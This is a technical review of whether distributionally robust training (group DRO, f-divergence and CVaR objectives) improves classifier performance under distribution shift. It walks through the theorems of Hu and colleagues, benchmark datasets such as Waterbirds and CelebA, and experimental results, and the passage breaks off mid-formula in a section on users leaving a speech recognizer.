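# Does distributionally robust training improve performance on shifted data? The evidence

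## What is distributionally robust training, and how is its success measured?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a predictive model to do well on the worst distribution in a chosen set, not just on the average of its training data. A distribution describes how often each kind of example occurs. Ordinary training assumes that examples will occur about as often in use as they did in training, an assumption DRO drops. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to operations research and consider it a natural fit for machine learning, where nobody knows for certain what data a finished model will face.

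Distribution shift is a mismatch between training data and later data, and it can make models much less accurate. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted flu incidence from Internet searches. The model worked remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes medical models that learn from a few hospitals and lose accuracy at others, where staff stain and scan tissue differently. Most of the founding experiments on whether DRO helps in such cases date from 2018 to 2023, and they all compare the same two objectives.

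### The two objectives

Suppose a model has parameters $\theta$ and has to predict a label $y$ from an input $x$. A loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is the textbook name for ordinary training, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

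DRO replaces the single training distribution with a set of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$, the ambiguity set (some papers say uncertainty set). It minimizes the largest expected loss that any member of the set can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta),$$

where $L_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss when the examples come from $Q$.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game. The learner picks a model, and an adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ that gives that model the highest expected loss. The learner tries to make this worst-case loss as low as possible. If $\mathcal{Q}$ holds only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and DRO is the same as ERM. The effect of DRO therefore depends almost entirely on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$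 contains.

The goal in classification is a low share of wrong answers, but that share changes in jumps and is hard to optimize, so training uses a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy loss. The objective therefore controls the substitute, while papers usually report accuracy.

### Group DRO

The easiest ambiguity set to picture is built from groups. A group is a subset of the data, usually one combination of class label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ as all mixtures of $m$ groups that the trainer specifies in advance. Each mixture gives group $g$ a weight $q_g \geq 0$, and the weights sum to one.

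That is an infinite set, yet only $m$ of its members matter. Write $L_g$ for the model's expected loss on group $g$. Under a mixture, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g ,$$

which is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight sits on the worst group. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (if two groups tie for worst, either will do), and the objective shrinks to

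$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g .$$

Sagawa and colleagues use an algorithm that shifts weight toward high-loss groups during training. The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model makes its predictions at test time without group labels.

Comparing two hypothetical models shows the effect of changing the objective. Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the data and a minority group makes up 10%.

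| | Error on majority (90%) | Error on minority (10%) | Average error | Largest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| Model B | 11% | 15% | 11.4% | 15% |

Model A's average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9, and model B's is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.4. Minimizing the largest group error rather than the average therefore means choosing B over A, which raises average error by 2.4 points.

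Which model does better depends on the minority's share of the later data. If that share is $p$, model A errs on $5 + 40p$ percent of cases and model B on $11 + 4p$ percent, so B does better when $p$ is above $1/6$. With an even split, A errs on 25% of cases and B on 13%. But a shift can also shrink the minority. If its share falls to 5%, the robust model, B, does worse, with an error rate of 11.2% compared with 7% for A.

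### Ambiguity sets that need no groups

Group labels cost money, and often nobody knows which groups to name. f-divergence DRO avoids the problem by allowing every reweighting of the training distribution up to some limit. An f-divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ has moved from the training distribution $P$. Take the ratio of the two probabilities (or densities) at each point, feed it to a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and average the result under $P$:

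$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right].$$

Setting $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence as Levy and colleagues write it (some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the divergence). The ambiguity set is then the ball of all distributions $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$, where the trainer picks the radius $\rho$.

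Hu and colleagues spell out what the ball means on a finite training set. The adversary gives each example a weight $r_i \ge 0$. The weights must average one, and the average of $f(r_i)$ must stay below the radius. The loss becomes $\frac1N\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i$, so the adversary can only change how much existing examples count. A kind of input with zero probability in training, such as a slide from a new hospital, keeps zero probability in every distribution in the ball.

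To protect the minority in the example above, the ball must be large enough for the adversary to put weight 10 on the minority and 0 on everyone else. The chi-square divergence of that shift is ½(0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1²) = 4.5. For a group with share $p$ the formula is ½(1/p − 1), so a group that makes up 1% of the data needs a radius of 49.5. A ball that large also contains the distribution that puts all its weight on any other 1% of the data, such as the blurriest photographs or the examples with wrong labels. Sagawa and colleagues work with groups for this reason, arguing that large general-purpose sets can make models overly pessimistic by training them for implausible distributions. Group DRO allows equally large shifts, but only by reweighting whole groups.

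The radius also distinguishes two bodies of work that share a name. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that some researchers shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. These researchers want to protect against random variation in a finite sample, and they assume that the test and training distributions are the same. Because an actual shift calls for a fixed radius, good results with a shrinking radius are not evidence about performance on shifted data.

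CVaR-DRO is a close relative with an easier interpretation. The name comes from conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance. The adversary distributes a total weight of one over the $N$ examples, and no example may receive more than $1/(\alpha N)$. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.2$ the cap is one half, so the adversary puts half the weight on each of the two worst examples. In general the objective is the average loss on the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives back ERM. Levy and colleagues also state the equivalent form that many algorithms use:

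$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and examples with a loss below it add nothing to the sum. If the two largest of ten losses are 3 and 2, then $\eta = 2$ gives 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, the average of those two losses.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. The method is attractive because, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the objective bounds the loss of the 10% minority in the example without anyone having to identify that minority. It also bounds the loss of every other tenth of the data, so it has the same problem with blurry photographs as the large ball.

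A Wasserstein set contains the distributions you can reach by moving the training examples a limited distance on average, so these distributions can include inputs that never appeared in training. Hu and colleagues link Wasserstein sets to robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

### Three claims that "more robust" can stand for

Papers on DRO report several kinds of success, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

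The most modest claim is that training reduced the worst-case loss on the training data. The algorithm minimizes this loss, so a reduction means that the optimization worked. Much of the theory is about this optimization. For instance, Levy and colleagues prove how many gradient computations it takes to get close to the minimum of a DRO objective.

A stronger claim is that worst-group accuracy increased on test data. This is the model's accuracy on new examples from the group where it does worst, among groups that all appeared in training. The stronger claim does not follow from the modest one. Sagawa and colleagues define a group's generalization gap as the difference between the model's expected loss on new examples from that group and its average loss on the group's training examples, and small groups tend to have larger gaps. A large network can fit every training example, which is called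 interpolation. If a group has only a few dozen training examples, the network can memorize them all, reach almost zero loss on them, and still fail on new examples from that group.

The claim that most people care about is that accuracy went up on data from a new source, such as another hospital. Here the mathematics gives less than it may seem to. Duchi and Namkoong state the guarantee: if the test distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, its expected loss is no higher than the worst-case loss that the training procedure minimized. Slides from a new hospital need not be any mixture of slides from the old ones, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Even inside the set it is only a ceiling. Duchi and Namkoong say themselves that for shifts other than the worst case, the formulation does not on its face guarantee better performance than ERM. The 5% minority above is a case of this: the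 distribution lies inside the set, the ceiling holds, and model A still beats model B. (The guarantee also concerns the true distribution, and trainers only ever have a sample from it.)

### Kinds of shift

The difference between the last two claims matches a distinction in Koh and colleagues' benchmark. They treat all the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution, and ask how the mixture changes between training and testing.

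In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data and only the proportions change. The usual score is accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. In a domain shift, the test domains do not occur in the training data, such as new hospitals, cameras or countries. The usual score is then average accuracy, and researchers call the task domain generalization. Group DRO's ambiguity set describes subpopulation shift exactly. It is an imperfect proxy for domain shift, since a model that does well on every training hospital may not do well on a new one. Many real problems combine the two shifts. For example, Koh and colleagues include a satellite-image task in which the test images come from later years than the training images (a domain shift) and the score is accuracy on the worst geographic region (a subpopulation shift).

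Another distinction cuts across this one. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, separate three things that can change:

- the inputs, $p(x)$, which is covariate shift
- the frequency of the labels, $p(y)$, which is label shift
- the label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, which is concept shift

New staining at a hospital changes the colors of the slides but not whether a given slide shows a tumor, so this is mainly a change in the inputs. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the right answer for the same input changes. The task is to guess a research preprint's field from its title. The phrase "neural network attack" used to indicate computer security and gradually came to indicate machine learning, so even a model that learned the old answer perfectly is now wrong. Gardner and colleagues add that almost all real shifts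 are an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift.

Spurious correlations complicate this. A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in every group. The label's relationship to the whole input may stay fixed even when its relationship to the one feature the model has learned to rely on changes considerably.

### Four standard datasets

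Four datasets with known spurious correlations carry much of the evidence on group DRO.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
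| CivilComments | toxic or not | mentions of eight identities | 16, overlapping | 269,038 | toxic comments that mention "other religions" |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training set correctly. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four counts, but with the bird names and the background names both swapped.

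In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the bird. A plain average over the test set would therefore reflect a different mix of groups from the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. "Average accuracy" on Waterbirds usually means this reweighted figure.

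CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. By Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. A model can therefore do well on average by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, but this makes it more likely to misclassify the 1,387 blond men.

In MultiNLI, a language task, the model is given two sentences and has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation to write a contradiction. As a result, 76.1% of the pairs with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of these words.

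CivilComments holds about 450,000 comments on online articles, with crowdworkers' judgments on whether each is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues split each identity by label, which makes 16 groups, and report the lowest accuracy among them. They split by label because a model could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The groups don't fit group DRO neatly because one comment can mention several identities and so belong to several groups. Idrissi and colleagues follow earlier work and train group DRO on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

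Scores on CivilComments need some care to interpret. The smallest group in the test set has only 520 comments, and results vary enough between training runs that Koh and colleagues average over five runs, instead of the three they use for most of their datasets. Studies also use different versions of the dataset. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 148,304 training comments, a little over half the number above.

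### Scores, tuning and the larger benchmarks

Worst-group accuracy is the main score for subpopulation shift. For domain shift, Gardner and colleagues use the shift gap, which is accuracy on the test domains minus accuracy on new examples from the training domains. A method can shrink this gap by doing worse on the training domains, so the gap means little without both accuracies. A related measure, effective robustness, is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on unshifted data predicts. It distinguishes models that handle shift well from models that are more accurate overall.

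Researchers often use group-labelled validation data, which are held-out examples with known groups, to choose the learning rate, the strength of any penalties and when to stop training. They keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues point out that every method in their comparison needs such data for this tuning, including the methods that use no group labels in training. The phrase "no group labels" in a paper may therefore refer only to the training set.

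Five collections of datasets supply the larger comparisons:

- WILDS, from Koh and colleagues, has ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, among them tumor slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, and CivilComments.
- DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) present in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, has seven image datasets on which a model trains on several domains and faces one it has never seen.
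- SubpopBench, from Yang and colleagues, compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data.
- TableShift, from Gardner and colleagues, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data, such as hospital readmission and loan repayment.
- Wild-Time, from Yao and colleagues, has five datasets on which a model trains on earlier years and faces later ones.

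## When does a worst-case objective return the ordinary classifier?

In 2018, Hu and colleagues proved that in classification, f-divergence DRO often produces the same classifier as ERM, even though it lets an adversary reweight the training data freely within a ball. They proved this first for the error rate and then, under more assumptions, for the smooth losses used in training.

### When the loss is the error rate

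The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A model's ordinary risk is its error rate on the training distribution, and its adversarial risk is its highest error rate under any distribution in the ball. Hu and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that both risks rank models in the same order, except that models with an adversarial risk of 1 are tied on that measure even if their ordinary risks differ. The theorem holds for every f-divergence, radius and model class, and for a finite training set as well as the true distribution.

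The proof uses the fact that every misclassified example has the same 0-1 loss, 1. If the adversary gives two of these examples different weights, it can replace both weights with their average without changing the total weight on errors, and because $f$ is convex, the divergence can't rise. The same argument applies to the correctly classified examples. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for everything else, so the worst-case loss depends only on the share of the data that the model misclassifies.

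For the Pearson divergence, the rest takes a few lines. Here $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, which is twice the chi-square divergence defined earlier. Let $e$ be the error rate, $\delta$ the radius and $q = e\,r_1$ the error rate after reweighting. The weights must average one, so $r_0=(1-q)/(1-e)$, and the divergence is

$$e\left(\frac{q}{e}-1\right)^2+(1-e)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}-1\right)^2=\frac{(q-e)^2}{e}+\frac{(q-e)^2}{1-e}=\frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

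The adversary spends its whole budget. Setting this expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $q$ gives the adversarial risk:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}.$$

The formula holds until the worst-case error reaches 1, at $e = 1/(1+\delta)$. Beyond that point, the adversary can put all the weight on errors, so every model has a worst-case error of 1. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, derive the same formula with $2\rho$ in place of $\delta$ because they keep the factor of ½ in the divergence.

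With $\delta = 0.5$, the numbers come out as follows. The last column solves the corresponding equation for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

| Ordinary error | Adversarial risk, Pearson | Adversarial risk, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 31% | 50% |
| 12% | 35% | 53% |
| 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

The KL figures are higher because the Pearson divergence penalizes large weights more heavily, which makes it harder for the adversary to concentrate on a small part of the data. But both columns rise with the error rate, so a model with more errors never scores better under either divergence.

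In the formula, $e(1-e)$ is the variance of the 0-1 loss, so the adversarial risk is the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. With most losses, two models can have the same average loss but different standard deviations. The 0-1 loss is an exception because its average determines its standard deviation, so the penalty adds no information.

A trainer who picks the regularization strength by adversarial 0-1 risk will therefore also pick a setting with the lowest ordinary error, unless the adversarial risk has already reached 1.

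The worst-case probability of an event over such a ball depends only on the event's ordinary probability, and a classification error is one such event. This result predates its use in machine learning. Aigner-Horev and colleagues trace it to papers from 2013 and 2016 on chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad event in an optimization problem.

Two models with equal error rates can perform differently after a particular shift. The worst case over the ball can't reflect this difference, because each model is evaluated on a different distribution, one concentrated on that model's own mistakes.

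### CVaR, and a way out by drawing lots

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, extend the result to CVaR-DRO with a very short proof. A model with error rate $e$ makes $eN$ errors, and the cap of $1/(\alpha N)$ per example lets the adversary put a total weight of $e/\alpha$ on them, up to a maximum of one:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

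At $\alpha = 0.1$, every classifier with an accuracy of 90% or less therefore has the maximum loss.

The proof assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and Zhai and colleagues avoid the result by dropping that assumption. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two err on the same example, picking one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90%. But each example now has at most a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ drops from 1 to 0.2. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR loss than a deterministic one with the same average error.

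They tested this with ensembles of 50 or 100 networks on CelebA, two common image benchmarks and a table of criminal recidivism records. The ensembles had a much lower CVaR loss on test data than a single ERM network when $\alpha$ was small, and about the same loss when $\alpha$ was large.

This may not help much with an actual shift. On any one test distribution, the expected accuracy of a randomly drawn model is the average of the individual models' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the best model in the ensemble. Drawing at random offers protection when nobody knows which distribution will come. Zhai and colleagues add that the model with the lowest CVaR loss need not have the lowest worst-group loss. They also point out that people could game a randomized decision, for instance by reapplying for a credit card until they are approved.

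### The same ranking can require more data

Even where ERM and DRO agree on the best model, a low adversarial risk is much harder to reach than a low error rate. Under the Pearson formula with $\delta = 0.5$, an adversarial risk of 1% requires an ordinary error rate of about 0.02%. The formula's square root is steepest near zero, so it magnifies small errors in estimating a rare event.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues work out how many training examples this takes for model classes of limited complexity (finite VC dimension). If some model in the class makes no errors, reaching an ordinary error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while reaching an adversarial risk of $\varepsilon$ with a chi-square ball of fixed radius takes a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If no perfect model exists, the number needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best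 model's ordinary error already grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The chi-square ball doesn't change that exponent, though a wider ball requires more data.

They also show that ERM attains these rates up to logarithmic factors and that no learning method can do fundamentally better. For 0-1 loss, then, collecting more data is the way to lower the worst-case error over a chi-square ball, and a special robust algorithm adds little. The KL case remains open. They suspect that the data required may grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$, because a KL ball can inflate rare errors much more than a chi-square ball can.

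### Smooth losses and unlimited models

With a smooth loss, a confident mistake no longer has the same loss as a narrow one. Its loss is higher, so the adversary can give it more weight. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply, and Hu and colleagues need other arguments.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the trainer knows the true distribution and can choose any function at all (technically, any measurable one). The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label for every input, which gives the lowest possible error rate. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing its average over all functions yields that classifier. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses all have this property. Hu and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst-case average of such a loss over an f-divergence ball also leads to the Bayes-optimal predictions for the training distribution. (They require a differentiable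 $f$ and a loss that treats the classes symmetrically. There is also a loophole: where the adversary puts no weight, a robust solution may predict anything. But at least one solution is Bayes-optimal everywhere.)

An example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose 70% of cases with a given input have label 1 and 30% have label 0, but the robust classifier predicts 0. That prediction can only be optimal if the adversary gives each label-0 case more than 7/3 the weight of a label-1 case, so that label 0 has more total weight. But since the classifier predicts 0, the label-1 cases have the higher loss. An adversary maximizing the loss would move weight toward them, so the original weights were not the worst case.

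Only the predicted labels have to match. The robust model might give label 1 a score of 0.55 where the ordinary model gives 0.7.

The assumption of an unlimited model does much of the work here. A classifier that already gives the best possible answer to every single input has no reason to sacrifice one kind of input for another, however common each kind is. A trade-off between majority and minority arises when the model is too simple, or the data too few, to serve both. (Interpolation makes the two objectives coincide for a separate reason, since both training losses are then close to zero.)

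### A steeper loss, and trouble with outliers

Theorem 3 applies to finite data and restricted models, including neural networks, as long as the model outputs a single number, as in binary classification. Stationary points are parameter settings where the gradient is zero, so training can stop there. Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point of f-divergence DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a different loss, which they call steeper.

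To see where the new loss comes from, look at the gradient of the robust objective. It is the average of the gradients for the individual examples, each multiplied by the adversary's weight. The adversary gives more weight to examples with a higher loss and can treat equal losses equally, so the weight is a non-decreasing function $h$ of the loss. That makes it possible to fold the weight into the loss:

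$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's output.

With the KL divergence, the weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the radius. Suppose training uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size measures confidence. If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic loss, $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, gives $-e^{-m}$, which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. So when $\gamma$ is 1, robust training with the logistic loss ends at a stationary point of ordinary training with the exponential loss.

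The choice between the logistic and exponential losses makes a large difference for outliers. Suppose a photograph has the wrong label and the model confidently predicts a different one, giving a margin of −5, while an ordinary photograph lies on the decision boundary, with a margin of 0. Under the logistic loss, the mislabelled photograph influences training about twice as strongly as the ordinary one (the slopes are 0.99 and 0.5). Under the exponential loss, it influences training 148 times as strongly.

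Hu and colleagues show that under mild conditions the steeper loss is convex and classification-calibrated. They conclude that f-divergence DRO still optimizes for the best classifier on the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers, which does more harm than good.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the theorem supports. The steeper loss depends on the weights at the solution, so it can't be specified before training. Two calibrated losses are guaranteed to agree on the best classifier only when the model class is unrestricted. A linear model may learn different boundaries under the logistic and exponential losses, and the exponential-loss boundary could do better on a particular shift. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, but it doesn't rule it out.

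Regression differs because the trainer often cares about the same loss in training and in use, such as the squared error. A lower worst-case loss is then the actual goal, and the steeper loss can help to reach it. Outliers remain a danger, and Hu and colleagues advise making sure that the data contain none.

### Tying the weights together

All three proofs depend on the adversary being able to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a version of DRO in which it can't. The trainer sorts the examples into categories, for instance by class, subclass, or time and place of collection. The adversary can change the proportions of the categories within an f-divergence ball, but it can't change the relative weights of examples within a category. Group DRO also lets the adversary reweight only whole categories, but it doesn't limit how far the proportions can move.

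For the Pearson divergence and a radius that isn't too large, the resulting "structural adversarial risk" is

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\bigl(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\bigr)^2},$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ and $R_z$ is the model's risk on it. The penalty is again a standard deviation, but now it measures how unevenly the errors fall across categories, and the average error rate no longer determines that. For the two hypothetical models introduced earlier, with average errors of 9% and 11.4%, the free adversary with $\delta = 0.5$ gives 29% and 34%. Tying the weights within the majority and the minority gives 17.5% and 12.2%, so the order flips.

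The steeper-loss argument also fails when weights are tied within each group. Two examples with the same loss can then receive different weights because they belong to different groups, so the weights can't be written as a function of the loss alone.

Training with a worst-case objective can amount to ordinary training on a different mix of data. Sagawa and colleagues prove that with convex losses and a convex set of parameters, the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under one particular distribution in the ambiguity set. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) shows that, even without convexity, every local minimum of the DRO problem over a finite list of distributions is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of them. A group-based objective can therefore give a different classifier from ERM on the original data. A trainer who knew the right mixture could look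 for that classifier by ordinary training, but the mixture depends on the losses and the distributions, so the trainer doesn't know it in advance.

### What happened in the experiments

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, f-divergence DRO and their structured version on eight datasets of 748 to 70,000 examples. They used linear models with the cross-entropy loss, chose the regularization strength by cross-validation and averaged the results over 50 random training/test splits. In the main experiment, the categories were the classes, so the assumed shift was a change in class frequencies. To measure structural adversarial risk, they let an adversary reweight whole classes of the held-out data and recorded the error rate. The table shows their results for the KL divergence with $\delta = 0.5$.

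| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | f-divergence DRO | Structured DRO | Structural adversarial risk: ERM | f-divergence DRO | Structured DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Fourclass | 24.0% | 25.7% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| Phishing | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
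| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9% | 30.6% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

On Adult, a census dataset, f-divergence DRO did no better than ERM after the shift, while the structured version cut the error from 30.4% to 19.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. Across the eight datasets, the structured version beat ERM under the shift on seven and matched it on Satimage. f-divergence DRO beat ERM on only two, Blood and Letter, and its results on Blood varied widely between splits. It also had a higher ordinary error than ERM on every dataset, so by Theorem 1 it did worse than ERM even on the 0-1 version of its own objective.

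In the same experiment, f-divergence DRO lowered the worst-case logistic loss on Adult from 1.28 to 0.69 by moving almost all of its predicted probabilities close to one half. A model that gives both classes a probability of exactly one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every example, so no reweighting of the examples can raise its average loss. The robust model's unweighted loss was 0.65, about double ERM's 0.33. Its error rate barely changed because a correct prediction counts the same toward accuracy whether the model slightly favors the right class or is nearly certain of it. The lower worst-case loss might matter to someone who uses the predicted probabilities, but it did not improve accuracy.

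A second experiment merged classes and let the proportions of the original classes shift. On MNIST, for example, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones as the proportions of the ten digits changed. With the KL divergence, the structured version beat ERM on all four datasets, by as much as 62.1% to 50.5% on Satimage, while f-divergence DRO was worse than ERM on all four. The Pearson divergence allowed milder shifts and gave smaller gains, and on Letter the structured version did slightly worse than ERM (38.9% against 38.0%).

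These tests favored the structured version. The adversary at test time used the same categories, divergence and radius as the training adversary, so the gains are for the shift that training assumed. The models were also linear, which limits how well they can fit every category at once. The experiments are stronger evidence that f-divergence DRO does not raise accuracy in this setting than that the structured version helps on unanticipated shifts.

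## Does robust training help when no groups are given?

Experiments by Hu and colleagues gave unfavorable results for f-divergence DRO, but two other papers from 2018 reported gains from it. In both, the adversary could reweight individual examples, and training used no group labels. Later studies on larger datasets reported less favorable results and attributed much of the problem to outliers.

### Typewritten digits and other hard cases

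Duchi and Namkoong's clearest result comes from digit recognition. They replaced up to 10% of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones, then fitted a linear classifier to neural network features of the images, using either ERM or chi-square DRO. The table gives error rates on typewritten test digits for a robust model with a radius of 50.

| Typewritten share of training data | All digits: ERM | All digits: DRO | Digit 9: ERM | Digit 9: DRO | Digit 6: ERM | Digit 6: DRO |
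|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 21.1% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Robust training raised the error rate on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and every model's error rate was below 1%.

A radius of 50 is large enough, by the formula ½(1/p − 1), to protect any group that makes up about 1% of the data or more. The gains fit this fairly well. Robust training cut the overall error on typewritten digits by 71% when they made up a tenth of the training data, by 14% when they made up a hundredth, and by only 3% when there were none. The last case is a domain shift, and the robust model did worse than ERM there on the digit 6. The setting also favored robust training. Handwritten digits were so easy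 for the models that a high loss was probably a good sign that a digit was typewritten.

In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognize 120 dog breeds from 12,000 photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and average accuracy from 28% to 38%. The gain in average accuracy is unexpected, because robust training is supposed to give up average performance to protect the worst cases. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training acted as a regularizer, reducing overfitting, and they say it is hard to draw conclusions from the result.

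They also predicted crime rates in 2,118 communities. Compared with standard regularized regression, the robust model had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error. Hu and colleagues' objection is weaker here because this is a regression task.

The simulated distribution shift is weaker evidence than it looks. Duchi and Namkoong rotated the rule that assigns labels to inputs but left the inputs alone, so this was a concept shift, not a covariate shift. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest under large rotations. But the direction of rotation was random, so no training method could have anticipated it. The robust models probably had lower loss because they made less extreme predictions. A model that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1 whatever the labels are, so a lower hinge loss under rotation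 need not mean fewer wrong answers.

### Groups that leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a shift that the model itself causes. People who get poor results from a speech recognizer stop using it, so they contribute less data to the next version, which then works even worse for them.

In their model, a group with $\lambda_t$ expected users in round $t$ has

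$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,\nu(R) + b$$

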